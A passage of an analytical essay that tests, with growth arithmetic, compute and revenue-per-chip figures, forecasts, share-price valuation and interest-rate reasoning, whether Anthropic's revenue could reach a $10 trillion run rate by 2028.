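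Anthropic's run rate grew 800% in 2025, to $9 billion. Under the rule, growth would slow to between 90% and 220% a year by the time the run rate reached $81 billion. In the three months to October 2026, it grew at a rate of 140% a year, well within that range. But Anthropic reached $81 billion in October 2026, earlier than the rule's predicted range of May to November 2027.

If the rule held from now on, starting from 140% growth, Anthropic would take about 21 years to reach $10 trillion with the gentler slowdown and about 90 with the steeper one. The rule comes from companies as small as a thousandth of Anthropic's size, so these figures are not sensible forecasts. They do show that Anthropic would not reach Larsen's ceiling by 2028 if it grew at all like an ordinary software company.

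Growth can also slow as time passes, rather than as a company gets larger. Measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, tenfold growth is 1 order of magnitude a year and threefold growth is about 0.5. Suppose Anthropic starts from $9 billion at the end of 2025 and grows by 1 order of magnitude in 2026, which is close to what happened. The table compares two rates of slowdown after 2026.

| End of year | Growth, halving each year | Revenue | Growth, falling by a fifth each year | Revenue |
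|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10x | $90 billion | 10x | $90 billion |
| 2027 | 3.2x | $285 billion | 6.3x | $568 billion |
| 2028 | 1.8x | $506 billion | 4.4x | $2.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 1.3x | $675 billion | 3.3x | $8.1 trillion |
| 2030 | 1.2x | $779 billion | 2.6x | $20.7 trillion |

If annual growth, measured in orders of magnitude, halves each year, the total approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so revenue never passes $9 billion × 10², or $900 billion. If it falls by a fifth each year, revenue reaches $10 trillion in March 2030, a little over a year after Larsen's range ends.

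More generally, if growth starts at 1 order of magnitude a year and falls by a fraction d each year, total growth is 1/d orders of magnitude. If it falls by a third each year, revenue grows by 3 orders of magnitude in total, approaching a limit of $9 trillion. Anthropic can therefore reach Larsen's ceiling only if its growth fades by less than about a third a year, and nobody can tell from three years of data whether it will.

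Revenue growth in 2027 should help distinguish the two paths, since one has revenue rising 3.2-fold that year and the other 6.3-fold. Growth over the latest three months was slower than both, at an annual pace of 2.4-fold. But the yearly growth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined run rate showed no slowdown up to 2026.

### Is AI different because it could do all work?

Uber's growth had to slow because people need only so many rides. A reply in the discussion of Larsen's post argues that AI has no such limit, because humans do everything in the economy and AI could in principle do everything humans can. On this view, companies that each served one market are the wrong comparison for AI companies.

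The reply is a good reason to expect a high revenue ceiling, but it doesn't show how fast revenue will approach it. It is also about what AI could eventually do, but customers pay for what current models can do.

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a very rough estimate of how much OpenAI could earn by making remote work more productive. It assumed that tasks people can do remotely account for about a fifth of world GDP, or $22 trillion. If AI made that work 10% more productive and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain, the company could earn about $220 billion a year. Revenue for the whole generative AI industry had reached about $175 billion by June 2026, close to that level and much sooner than most companies' history would suggest.

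But $10 trillion is 45 times as much. Even a company that captured half of the gain would earn that amount only if AI made all remote work about 90% more productive. Current models would have to improve a great deal, spread into physical work, or both.

Growth through a series of such improvements would look like a stack of S-curves, each starting slowly, speeding up, then levelling off as its market fills. If a new capability opens a new market before the old one is full, total revenue keeps climbing even though each market eventually levels off. For the total to keep growing tenfold a year with one new market each year, each market has to be about ten times as large as the one before.

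AI revenue has had at least two clear jumps of this kind, with slower growth in between. One followed the launch of ChatGPT, and another came after coding agents improved around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Agents that can take on large projects or automate office work outside coding could cause another jump, according to You and Bye, who leave open how many more there will be.

OpenAI's 2026 revenue shows how misleading one part of such a growth curve can be. In the spring, its run rate of about $25 billion implied growth of only 19% for the year, according to Semafor (2026). GPT-5.6, launched in July, then lifted the run rate above $40 billion, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). The run rate had doubled by September and then stalled, so extrapolating from either the spring or the summer would have produced a wrong forecast.

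Companies usually don't speed up again once their growth slows. McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow* examined about 3,000 software and internet companies and found that about 85% of the fastest growers could not sustain their growth rates. Fewer than a quarter of those that slowed ever regained their earlier rates. Both leading AI companies have already sped up after a slowdown at least once, which is some evidence that they differ from ordinary software firms.

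Office work is a large enough market to support the next growth curve, and perhaps the one after it. The timing is harder, because for Anthropic to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, new capabilities would have to arrive and customers would have to adopt them across much of the economy in about two years. Anthropic is also at risk if those capabilities come late. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that a plateau in coding could shrink the company's revenue base before it has built other businesses.

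### Better models or wider use?

You and Bye distinguish two sources of revenue growth. One is progress, meaning better models that can do more valuable work. The other is diffusion, meaning more people and companies using existing AI, or using it more. Diffusion usually slows after a few years because the number of possible customers is limited. Growth from progress can last as long as the models keep improving.

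The two are hard to separate because a better model also attracts new users. You and Bye therefore ask whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve. If it does, revenue can keep growing quickly as long as models improve. If customers instead adopt "AI" only once, better models will add much less revenue.

Anthropic's customer figures suggest that it has limited room left to grow by adding new large companies. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The number of Fortune 500 companies bringing in that much could therefore at most double.

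Most of the recent growth, however, seems to have come from existing customers. Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who cut back or left. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year, so if the retention figure covers all its customers, existing customers account for roughly three-quarters of its revenue. ICONIQ found that net revenue retention for software companies settled at around 110% to 120% in 2025.

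Diffusion and AI progress can raise revenue retention by the same amount, so retention alone doesn't show which is driving growth. A bank that gives Claude to 5,000 programmers instead of 500 will spend about ten times as much on an unchanged model, which is diffusion. A bank that keeps the same 500 programmers but lets better agents work for hours at a time might also spend ten times as much, but that increase comes mostly from progress.

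More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This doesn't necessarily mean that new models caused most of the growth in revenue.

But customers also switch to new models when their spending isn't growing. Suppose a company has steady sales of $100 million a quarter and replaces all its products every four months. Nearly all its revenue will come from products less than six months old, even though it isn't growing. Anthropic replaces its models about that quickly. It released at least three other versions of Opus between Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and Opus 5.5 in October 2026, so a customer still using a six-month-old model would usually be more than one version behind.

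The 80% figure is better evidence that Anthropic has to keep improving its models to keep its sales. Measuring how much new models add to sales would require knowing what customers would have spent if the old ones had remained the best available. The surge in the two companies' combined revenue after late 2025 is more informative about this. It began when coding agents improved, which suggests that progress contributed, but diffusion must have contributed too, since many companies were trying such agents for the first time.

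If the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stop improving, You and Bye still expect diffusion alone to make AI a trillion-dollar industry eventually. That would be a little more than a tripling, over an unknown number of years and shared among several companies. For one company to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, most of the remaining growth would have to come from better models.

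## Can computing power and prices support further tenfold growth?

Better models bring in money only if a company has enough chips to run them. Anthropic's revenue is by definition the product of two quantities:

revenue = inference compute × revenue per unit of inference compute

Inference compute is the computing power used to run models for customers rather than to train them. A company that earns $10,000 a year from each of a million inference chips has annual revenue of $10 billion. To reach $100 billion, it needs ten times as many chips, ten times as much revenue per chip, or a combination, such as three million chips at about $33,000 each.

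### Kokotajlo's objection

In a reply to Larsen's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen's colleague at the AI Futures Project, used this identity to challenge the first premise. Kokotajlo expected Anthropic's compute to only about triple each year. Tenfold revenue growth would then require revenue per unit of compute to rise by a factor of 10/3 (about 3.3) every year, or 37 over three years. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic had avoided this problem until then largely by giving customers a larger share of its compute, and would now have to charge more for each unit.

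Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) helps show what a factor of 37 means. It estimates that Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s (90% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.7 million). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that serves as the usual unit. With a run rate of $9 billion, Anthropic was earning about $7,600 a year per H100-equivalent. If its compute tripled every year, it would have about 32 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, and would need to earn about $310,000 a year from each to reach revenue of $10 trillion. That is roughly the pay of a senior software engineer at a large US technology company. Such revenue wouldn't be absurd if one H100-equivalent could do an engineer's work around the clock, but it is far above the current level.

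Another commenter replied that Anthropic's revenue had just tripled in three months, which seemed unlikely if Kokotajlo's comment was right. Kokotajlo admitted to being surprised but stood by the comment. Anthropic's accounts, published months later, suggest that both were partly right.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
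| Q4 2025 | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

The $2.08 comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and the latest compute bill comes from *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026). The other bills can be calculated from those two figures together with the half-year totals and yearly growth rates. The compute bill covers training and research as well as inference.

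In the first quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled while the compute bill rose by only about 16%. Revenue per unit of compute can therefore rise very fast, contrary to any reading of Kokotajlo that rules this out. But the arithmetic still holds, because that quarter's growth took one doubling of revenue per dollar of compute, and the 37-fold rise would require about five.

The surge may also have been hard to repeat. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so the supply was nearly fixed when demand jumped. Revenue per chip rose until new chips arrived in the third quarter. That quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year agreements, and revenue per dollar of compute fell for the first time in the table. Price cuts explain little of the drop, since adding back the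 roughly $600 million they cost would raise the third-quarter figure only from $1.71 to $1.77.

From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew about 12-fold, spending on compute grew 4.8-fold, and revenue per dollar of compute grew 2.5-fold. Most of the revenue growth therefore came with more spending on compute.

### Does Anthropic's compute triple each year?

Companies often measure compute by the electrical power of their data centres, in gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. The increase in 2026 would be more than 2.5-fold.

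Compute grows somewhat faster than power because newer chips do more calculations per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute quadrupled. If Anthropic's compute per watt also improves by about a third a year, its compute would grow 3.3-fold in 2026 and 2.7-fold in 2027, which makes Kokotajlo's "roughly triple" a good estimate.

Forecasts of compute have generally been more accurate than forecasts of revenue. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million H100-equivalents that March, which implies about 18 million at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

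The world's supply of AI compute limits how long any one company can keep expanding its compute faster than the rest. The total stock tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI together had only 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they still have room to grow faster than the total. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

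Tenfold growth would use up that room much sooner. Anthropic had about 7% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If its compute grew tenfold a year while the world's tripled, its share would be 25% at the end of 2026, 83% at the end of 2027 and 275% at the end of 2028. Larsen's ceiling is therefore out of reach by 2028 unless each unit of compute brings in more revenue.

Anthropic can also rent compute from rivals. A commenter on Larsen's post pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue grew so much faster than its compute, OpenAI could make a lot of money by selling compute to Anthropic. OpenAI has not done so, but in 2026 Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Anthropic was to pay up to $15 billion a year, twice what it had spent on all its compute in 2025. The agreement has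 since grown to about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute is delivered.

Such deals can lift Anthropic above its trend for a year or so. But at the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute, including Anthropic, had a combined total of only about five times Anthropic's own. Renting everything the other four had would have supported a little over eight months of growth at tenfold a year, assuming constant revenue per chip, and only if all four stopped building models.

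### How can each chip earn more?

The quickest way to support further revenue growth is to move chips from training and research to serving customers. Kokotajlo's account of past growth fits OpenAI, which increased the share of its compute used for inference between 2024 and 2025, to about half. It doesn't fit Anthropic over the past year. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic devoted at most 27% of its compute spending to serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier.

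Anthropic could therefore shift some compute to customers, but not enough to sustain Larsen's trend. Raising the share of compute that serves customers from 27% to 50% would less than double the compute available to them. Raising it to 100% would multiply that compute by 3.7, but this could happen only once and would leave nothing for training the next model.

But revenue per dollar of serving costs rose sixfold in one year, from $1.14 to $6.84. Serving costs rose 2.3-fold, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, while revenue rose 14-fold. The sixfold rise is well above the 3.3-fold that Kokotajlo's arithmetic requires, and it is the best evidence that Anthropic can keep growing much faster than its compute.

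The rise in revenue per unit of compute is also hard to repeat. Anthropic now keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents. Another sixfold rise would mean keeping almost 98 cents if compute prices stayed the same. Margins that high encourage rivals to charge less and chip owners to charge more.

More efficient models and chips let Anthropic do more work with the same hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory probably explains part of the difference. Agents work with long files and histories, and a chip producing an answer spends much of its time fetching that material from memory instead of calculating, so faster memory helps agents more than it helps other uses.

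Greater efficiency raises revenue per chip only if the company keeps part of the saving. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, while preserving its margins. If costs and prices both fall by 40%, a chip completes 1.67 times as many tasks at 0.6 times the price, so it brings in the same revenue as before. Customers get the whole benefit, at least until lower prices lead them to buy tasks they wouldn't have paid for before.

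That leaves work valuable enough to justify a higher price, and there were signs of such work in 2026. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that computing power had become about 30% cheaper each year for a decade, but that the cost of renting an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. The chip was four years old by then, and much better ones were on sale.

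Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold. If that continues, the price of using the largest models should rise, and ordinary users should move to smaller models as coders and other high-value users outbid them. The demand figures are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing those tokens are.

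Coding alone probably can't get Anthropic to $10 trillion in annual revenue. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. If all of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers did that on 250 days a year, their tokens would cost $2.25 trillion a year. Even that assumption is extravagant, because it comes to $75,000 per engineer, and many engineers earn less than that. The rest of the revenue would have to come from other kinds of work that are just as valuable to automate.

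### What would the compute for $10 trillion cost?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, as PYMNTS (2026) also calculates. Dividing each of Larsen's thresholds by 1.7 gives the compute bill it would imply at that ratio.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly compute bill | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $59 billion | Anthropic has committed to $71 billion for the year to September 2027 |
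| $1 trillion | $590 billion | The largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is nearly $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $5.9 trillion | About 5% of world GDP |

Anthropic has already ordered enough compute for the bottom of Larsen's range. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. A single year's bill of $5.9 trillion would be 13 times the amount due by 2030 and more than six times the total due through 2045.

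The whole industry is not building on that scale either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts industry spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, some of which goes to maintenance and future sites, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. These sums are for building data centres, whereas Anthropic's bill is mostly rent. The comparison therefore makes Anthropic's growth look easier to support than it is, because someone has to pay for the buildings and chips before anyone can rent them.

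Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on about 3.5 GW of compute, or roughly $11 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $5.9 trillion would pay for about 500 GW, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 had about 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects data centre demand of 156 GW in 2030. OpenAI, which has made larger bets on compute than Anthropic, is planning 30 GW by 2030, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

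One site with about 1.1 GW cost $35 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion. At those rates, building 500 GW would cost between $16 trillion and $25 trillion, nearly all of which would have to be spent before the end of 2028.

So $10 trillion by then is impossible at the current ratio of revenue to compute spending. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it would reach about $1.1 trillion a year at the end of 2028, and Anthropic would need to earn a little over $9 per dollar of compute, between five and six times the third-quarter figure. The ratio would have to roughly double every year, which is slower than its 2.5-fold rise over the past year. The $1.1 trillion is the most implausible part of the calculation, because one company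 would be spending more on compute than the whole industry is likely to invest in 2027.

Money may be less of an obstacle than equipment for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its run rate was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors lent $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors bought the other $4.5 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom's promise, so some were willing to take the risk of Anthropic not paying more or less directly.

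In October, banks and investors arranged a similar deal for $63 billion. But lending that works for $50 billion or $100 billion may not work for trillions. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), warns that supplier guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate the risk in the financial system.

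The physical limits are harder to overcome. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing only about 20% a year, so most growth in compute has to come from better chip designs and from using more of the machines for AI. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, complained in September of a "huge shortage" of power and labour. One of Anthropic's suppliers, building a data centre in upstate New York, competed for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic will now consider sites as small as 50 megawatts, a twentieth the size of the largest.

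### Do price cuts slow revenue growth?

OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, Yeni Şafak reports. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing a given amount of text with AI had fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

The rent of a chip can rise even as the price of its output collapses. Suppose a chip produces a million tokens an hour, which sell for $5. Better software and a smaller model then let it produce ten million, while the price per million drops by 80%, to $1. The chip now earns $10 an hour, twice as much as before. Falling token prices reduce revenue per chip only when they fall faster than efficiency improves.

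Cheap rivals could make that happen. Several developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are about four months behind the leading closed models, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. Moonshot, a Chinese company, charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April.

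Anthropic nevertheless received nearly two-thirds of customers' AI spending through Vercel. Developers apparently send routine work to cheap models and pay for Claude where quality matters. The 97% fall therefore overstates any fall in Anthropic's prices, because the average drops whenever cheap models gain traffic, even if no Claude customer pays less.

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That is plausible, and Axios makes a similar point by citing the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. But Larsen's premise requires revenue to grow rapidly. If usage grows tenfold in a year and prices fall by 90%, revenue stays the same. To grow tenfold after such a cut, Anthropic would have to sell a hundred times as many tokens and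 have the compute to produce them.

So far, a shortage of computing power has protected prices. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has consistently had more demand than compute, and a company that sells everything it can produce has little reason to cut prices deeply. The more data centres the industry builds, the weaker this protection becomes. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans compares forecasting where prices will settle to making a five-year forecast of the broadband market in 1998, which seems about right.

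### Revenue buys compute, which improves models

Revenue affects how fast compute grows, though Kokotajlo's objection treats the two as independent. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Anthropic's plans depend on this loop and on a tighter version in which its models do more of the research. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve that.

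Suppose a cautious company orders compute a year ahead and never commits to spending more than its current yearly revenue. If each dollar of compute brings in $1.70, revenue grows 1.7-fold a year. To grow tenfold at that ratio, the company would have to spend almost six times its current revenue on compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that such orders are easy to get wrong. Tenfold growth can't come from reinvested revenue alone, so it needs lenders willing to risk money far ahead of sales, or models that earn much more from each chip.

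Better models could supply the second of these, so the compute constraint doesn't settle the argument. If AI research speeds up enough, three times the compute might support ten times the revenue for another year or two. The 2026 surge was a small example. But serving customers and doing research require the same chips. When Anthropic moves compute to serving customers, it raises this year's revenue but has less left to develop the models that would raise next year's.

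The loop could break in several places. Models might improve, but competition might pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices. Revenue might grow while shortages of power or chips make each extra unit of compute more expensive, as happened in the third quarter. Or customers might stop increasing their spending for a while, and then the commitments would make matters worse. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, much of it regardless of how much compute it uses. If its revenue stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion, that bill would take 87% of it, and fees to cloud providers and other sales partners, at around a sixth of revenue, would bring the total above its revenue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit lines at the end of September, enough to survive a year without growth, but it would have little reason to order several times as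 much compute for the year after.

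## What growth do companies and investors expect?

Anthropic has to forecast its revenue because it orders compute a year or more ahead. It projects $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026). That is about a fiftieth of the $10 trillion that Larsen's trend gives for the end of that year.

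The gap is smaller when both figures are for revenue over the whole of 2028. A run rate of $10 trillion at the end of that year would mean about $4.3 trillion earned during the year, or 22 times Anthropic's projection. To meet its projection, Anthropic would need to grow by only about 70% a year from October's run rate of $81 billion.

### How good are the companies' forecasts?

Anthropic has usually forecast the next few months well. Weber and Renbarger reported in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025) that Anthropic expected a run rate of $9 billion by the end of that year, and it reached about that. Its forecast of at least $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was 6% too low. Its forecast for July was less accurate. It told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially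 for an IPO* (2026), and the run rate reportedly reached $65 billion.

Anthropic's forecasts for a year or more ahead have been much further off. The table compares its November 2025 targets, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), with the latest figures.

| Year | Revenue projected in November 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.7 billion | $4.59 billion (reported) |
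| 2026 | $15.2 billion | About $53 billion (estimate) |
| 2027 | $38.9 billion | – |
| 2028 | $70 billion | $190–200 billion (August 2026 projection) |

The estimate for 2026 is the $33.2 billion that Anthropic had earned by the end of September plus a fourth quarter at October's run rate. Another expectation from late 2025, about $26 billion for 2026, was also much too low.

Revenue in 2026 will therefore be about 3.5 times the November target. If the 2028 projection is too low by the same factor, Anthropic's revenue that year will be about $680 billion. But the 2028 projection was made two years ahead instead of one, so the error could compound. If it is too low by a factor of 3.5 for each year, revenue will be about 12 times the projection, or $2.4 trillion, which is still little more than half of the $4.3 trillion implied by Larsen's trend.

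Even that correction is probably too generous. Anthropic set its November targets just before coding agents improved and spending on them took off, so the miss reflects one large surprise. Revenue would reach $2.4 trillion only if equally large surprises followed in both 2027 and 2028.

OpenAI, by contrast, has recently forecast too much growth. It told investors in October 2026 that its run rate would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers (2026). The run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, so it would have to grow 40% in December to meet the forecast.

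Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its growth will slow. Nearly every fast-growing company gives this warning before listing, partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence about when the slowdown will come. The prospectus names a more specific risk, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026): "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees no chance of Anthropic meeting even its own projections. Mowshowitz, who quotes Marcus, calls them modest in many ways and would bet on them at good enough odds. Mowshowitz has the stronger case, since the run rate was growing at an annual pace of 140% even in the slow months before November, twice the pace needed to meet the 2028 projection.

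### Why Amodei would not bet on tenfold growth

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave a reason for Anthropic to plan for less growth than it hopes for. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but the company would have to order the compute to support that revenue long before knowing whether there would be enough demand.

Suppose Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, which Amodei counts as a $5 trillion commitment. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Forecasting errors that may seem small would produce far larger shortfalls. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of one year's compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

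A company in this position should order less compute than its average forecast would justify. If its managers think revenue is equally likely to be $1 trillion or $250 billion, their average forecast is $625 billion, but buying compute to match it would give the company an even chance of going bankrupt. They will buy closer to the lower figure and turn some customers away if demand is high. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for the full tenfold increase. Anthropic's orders, and any revenue plan that depends on them, may therefore understate what its managers expect.

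Profits depend on the same guess about demand. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on compute, uses half for research and half to serve customers, and takes in $150 billion in revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more of the compute goes to research and the profit disappears. Amodei concludes that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2026 fit this account. Revenue beat the forecast, and operating profit was $974 million instead of the projected $559 million.

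Amodei is cautious about revenue even though his timelines are short. He uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces as people, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. He thought there was a roughly even chance that such AI would arrive within one to three years, and at least a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten.

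He was less sure how soon revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years after the AI existed to reach the trillions, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. He still found it hard to imagine that revenue, apparently the whole industry's, would not reach the trillions before 2030. In the slowest path he considered plausible, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028, when the "country of geniuses" arrives, and reaches the trillions two years later.

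Patel doubted that these views were consistent. He argued that a real country of geniuses would be worth $5 trillion of compute even if no established company wanted to hire them, because they could start their own companies or improve the AI itself. He thought Anthropic's purchases looked more like those of a company that expected trillions in about ten years. Amodei replied that extra research compute brings diminishing returns, and that a company could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if it arrived a year late.

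The bankruptcy argument is sound, and it explains why Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence of when its managers expect AGI. But Amodei's revenue forecast should also be discounted somewhat, because his company was raising money and needed investors to believe in its growth.

### What does Anthropic's share price imply?

Stock market investors have been able to bet on that growth since November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq. It sold shares at $83, and they closed the first day at about $97. That valued the company at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later.

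A simple valuation gives the revenue that would justify this price. Shareholders want their investment to grow, so the company must be worth more in the future than it is today. Its future value is its revenue, times the share of revenue it keeps as profit, times the price investors pay per dollar of yearly profit (the price-earnings ratio). Rearranging gives

revenue needed = value today × (1 + yearly return)^years / (profit margin × price-earnings ratio).

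Suppose shareholders want a 12% annual return until the end of 2030, and that Anthropic then keeps 25% of its revenue as profit and trades at 25 times profit, much like a successful large technology company. Anthropic would then need revenue of $1.8 trillion × 1.12⁴ / (0.25 × 25), or about $450 billion a year. That is less than a twentieth of $10 trillion, even though the end of 2030 is two years after Larsen's range ends.

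The figure is consistent with Anthropic's own projection, since growth of about 50% a year would take revenue from $195 billion in 2028 to $450 billion in 2030. This is probably not a coincidence, because CNA reported that bankers and investors were valuing the company by applying multiples to its 2028 forecast. The share price is therefore not independent evidence that the forecast is right.

The first-day value of $1.8 trillion does limit how much weight investors can be giving to Larsen's trend. On the same assumptions, a company with $10 trillion of revenue at the end of 2028 would be worth $62.5 trillion. Discounted at 12% for two years, that is about $50 trillion today, or 28 times the first-day value. Investors paying $1.8 trillion can therefore be giving that outcome at most a one-in-28 chance, even if they expect the shares to be worthless otherwise. The chance could be higher if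 such a company would earn thin margins or trade at a lower multiple.

| Profit margin | Price-earnings ratio | Value at the end of 2028 | Highest chance consistent with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | $62.5 trillion | 4% |
| 25% | 10 | $25 trillion | 9% |
| 5% | 25 | $12.5 trillion | 18% |
| 5% | 10 | $5 trillion | 45% |

The bottom rows could be right. Competition could hold margins down, governments could tax the profits heavily, and Anthropic might have to issue many new shares to pay for its data centres, which would reduce the value of existing shares much as a thin margin would. But the shares would clearly be worth something without AGI. If the ordinary business alone were worth $1.5 trillion, the chance in the top row would fall from 4% to under 1%.

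Investors also seem to expect Anthropic's growth to slow quickly. They valued it at $1.8 trillion, about 34 times its 2026 revenue. In August, some other companies traded at higher multiples of their expected revenue for the year: 53 for Palantir, a software company, and almost 42 for SpaceX and Cloudflare.

### Should expected AGI raise interest rates?

Interest rates could be a cleaner measure of what investors expect from AI as a whole, because the price of one company's shares also depends on its competitors, margins and market share. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to soon either make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or cause human extinction.

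Either prospect gives people less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather spend more now, and people who expect to be dead have no use for savings. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates rise. A standard formula for this, the Ramsey rule with an added term for extinction, is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction,

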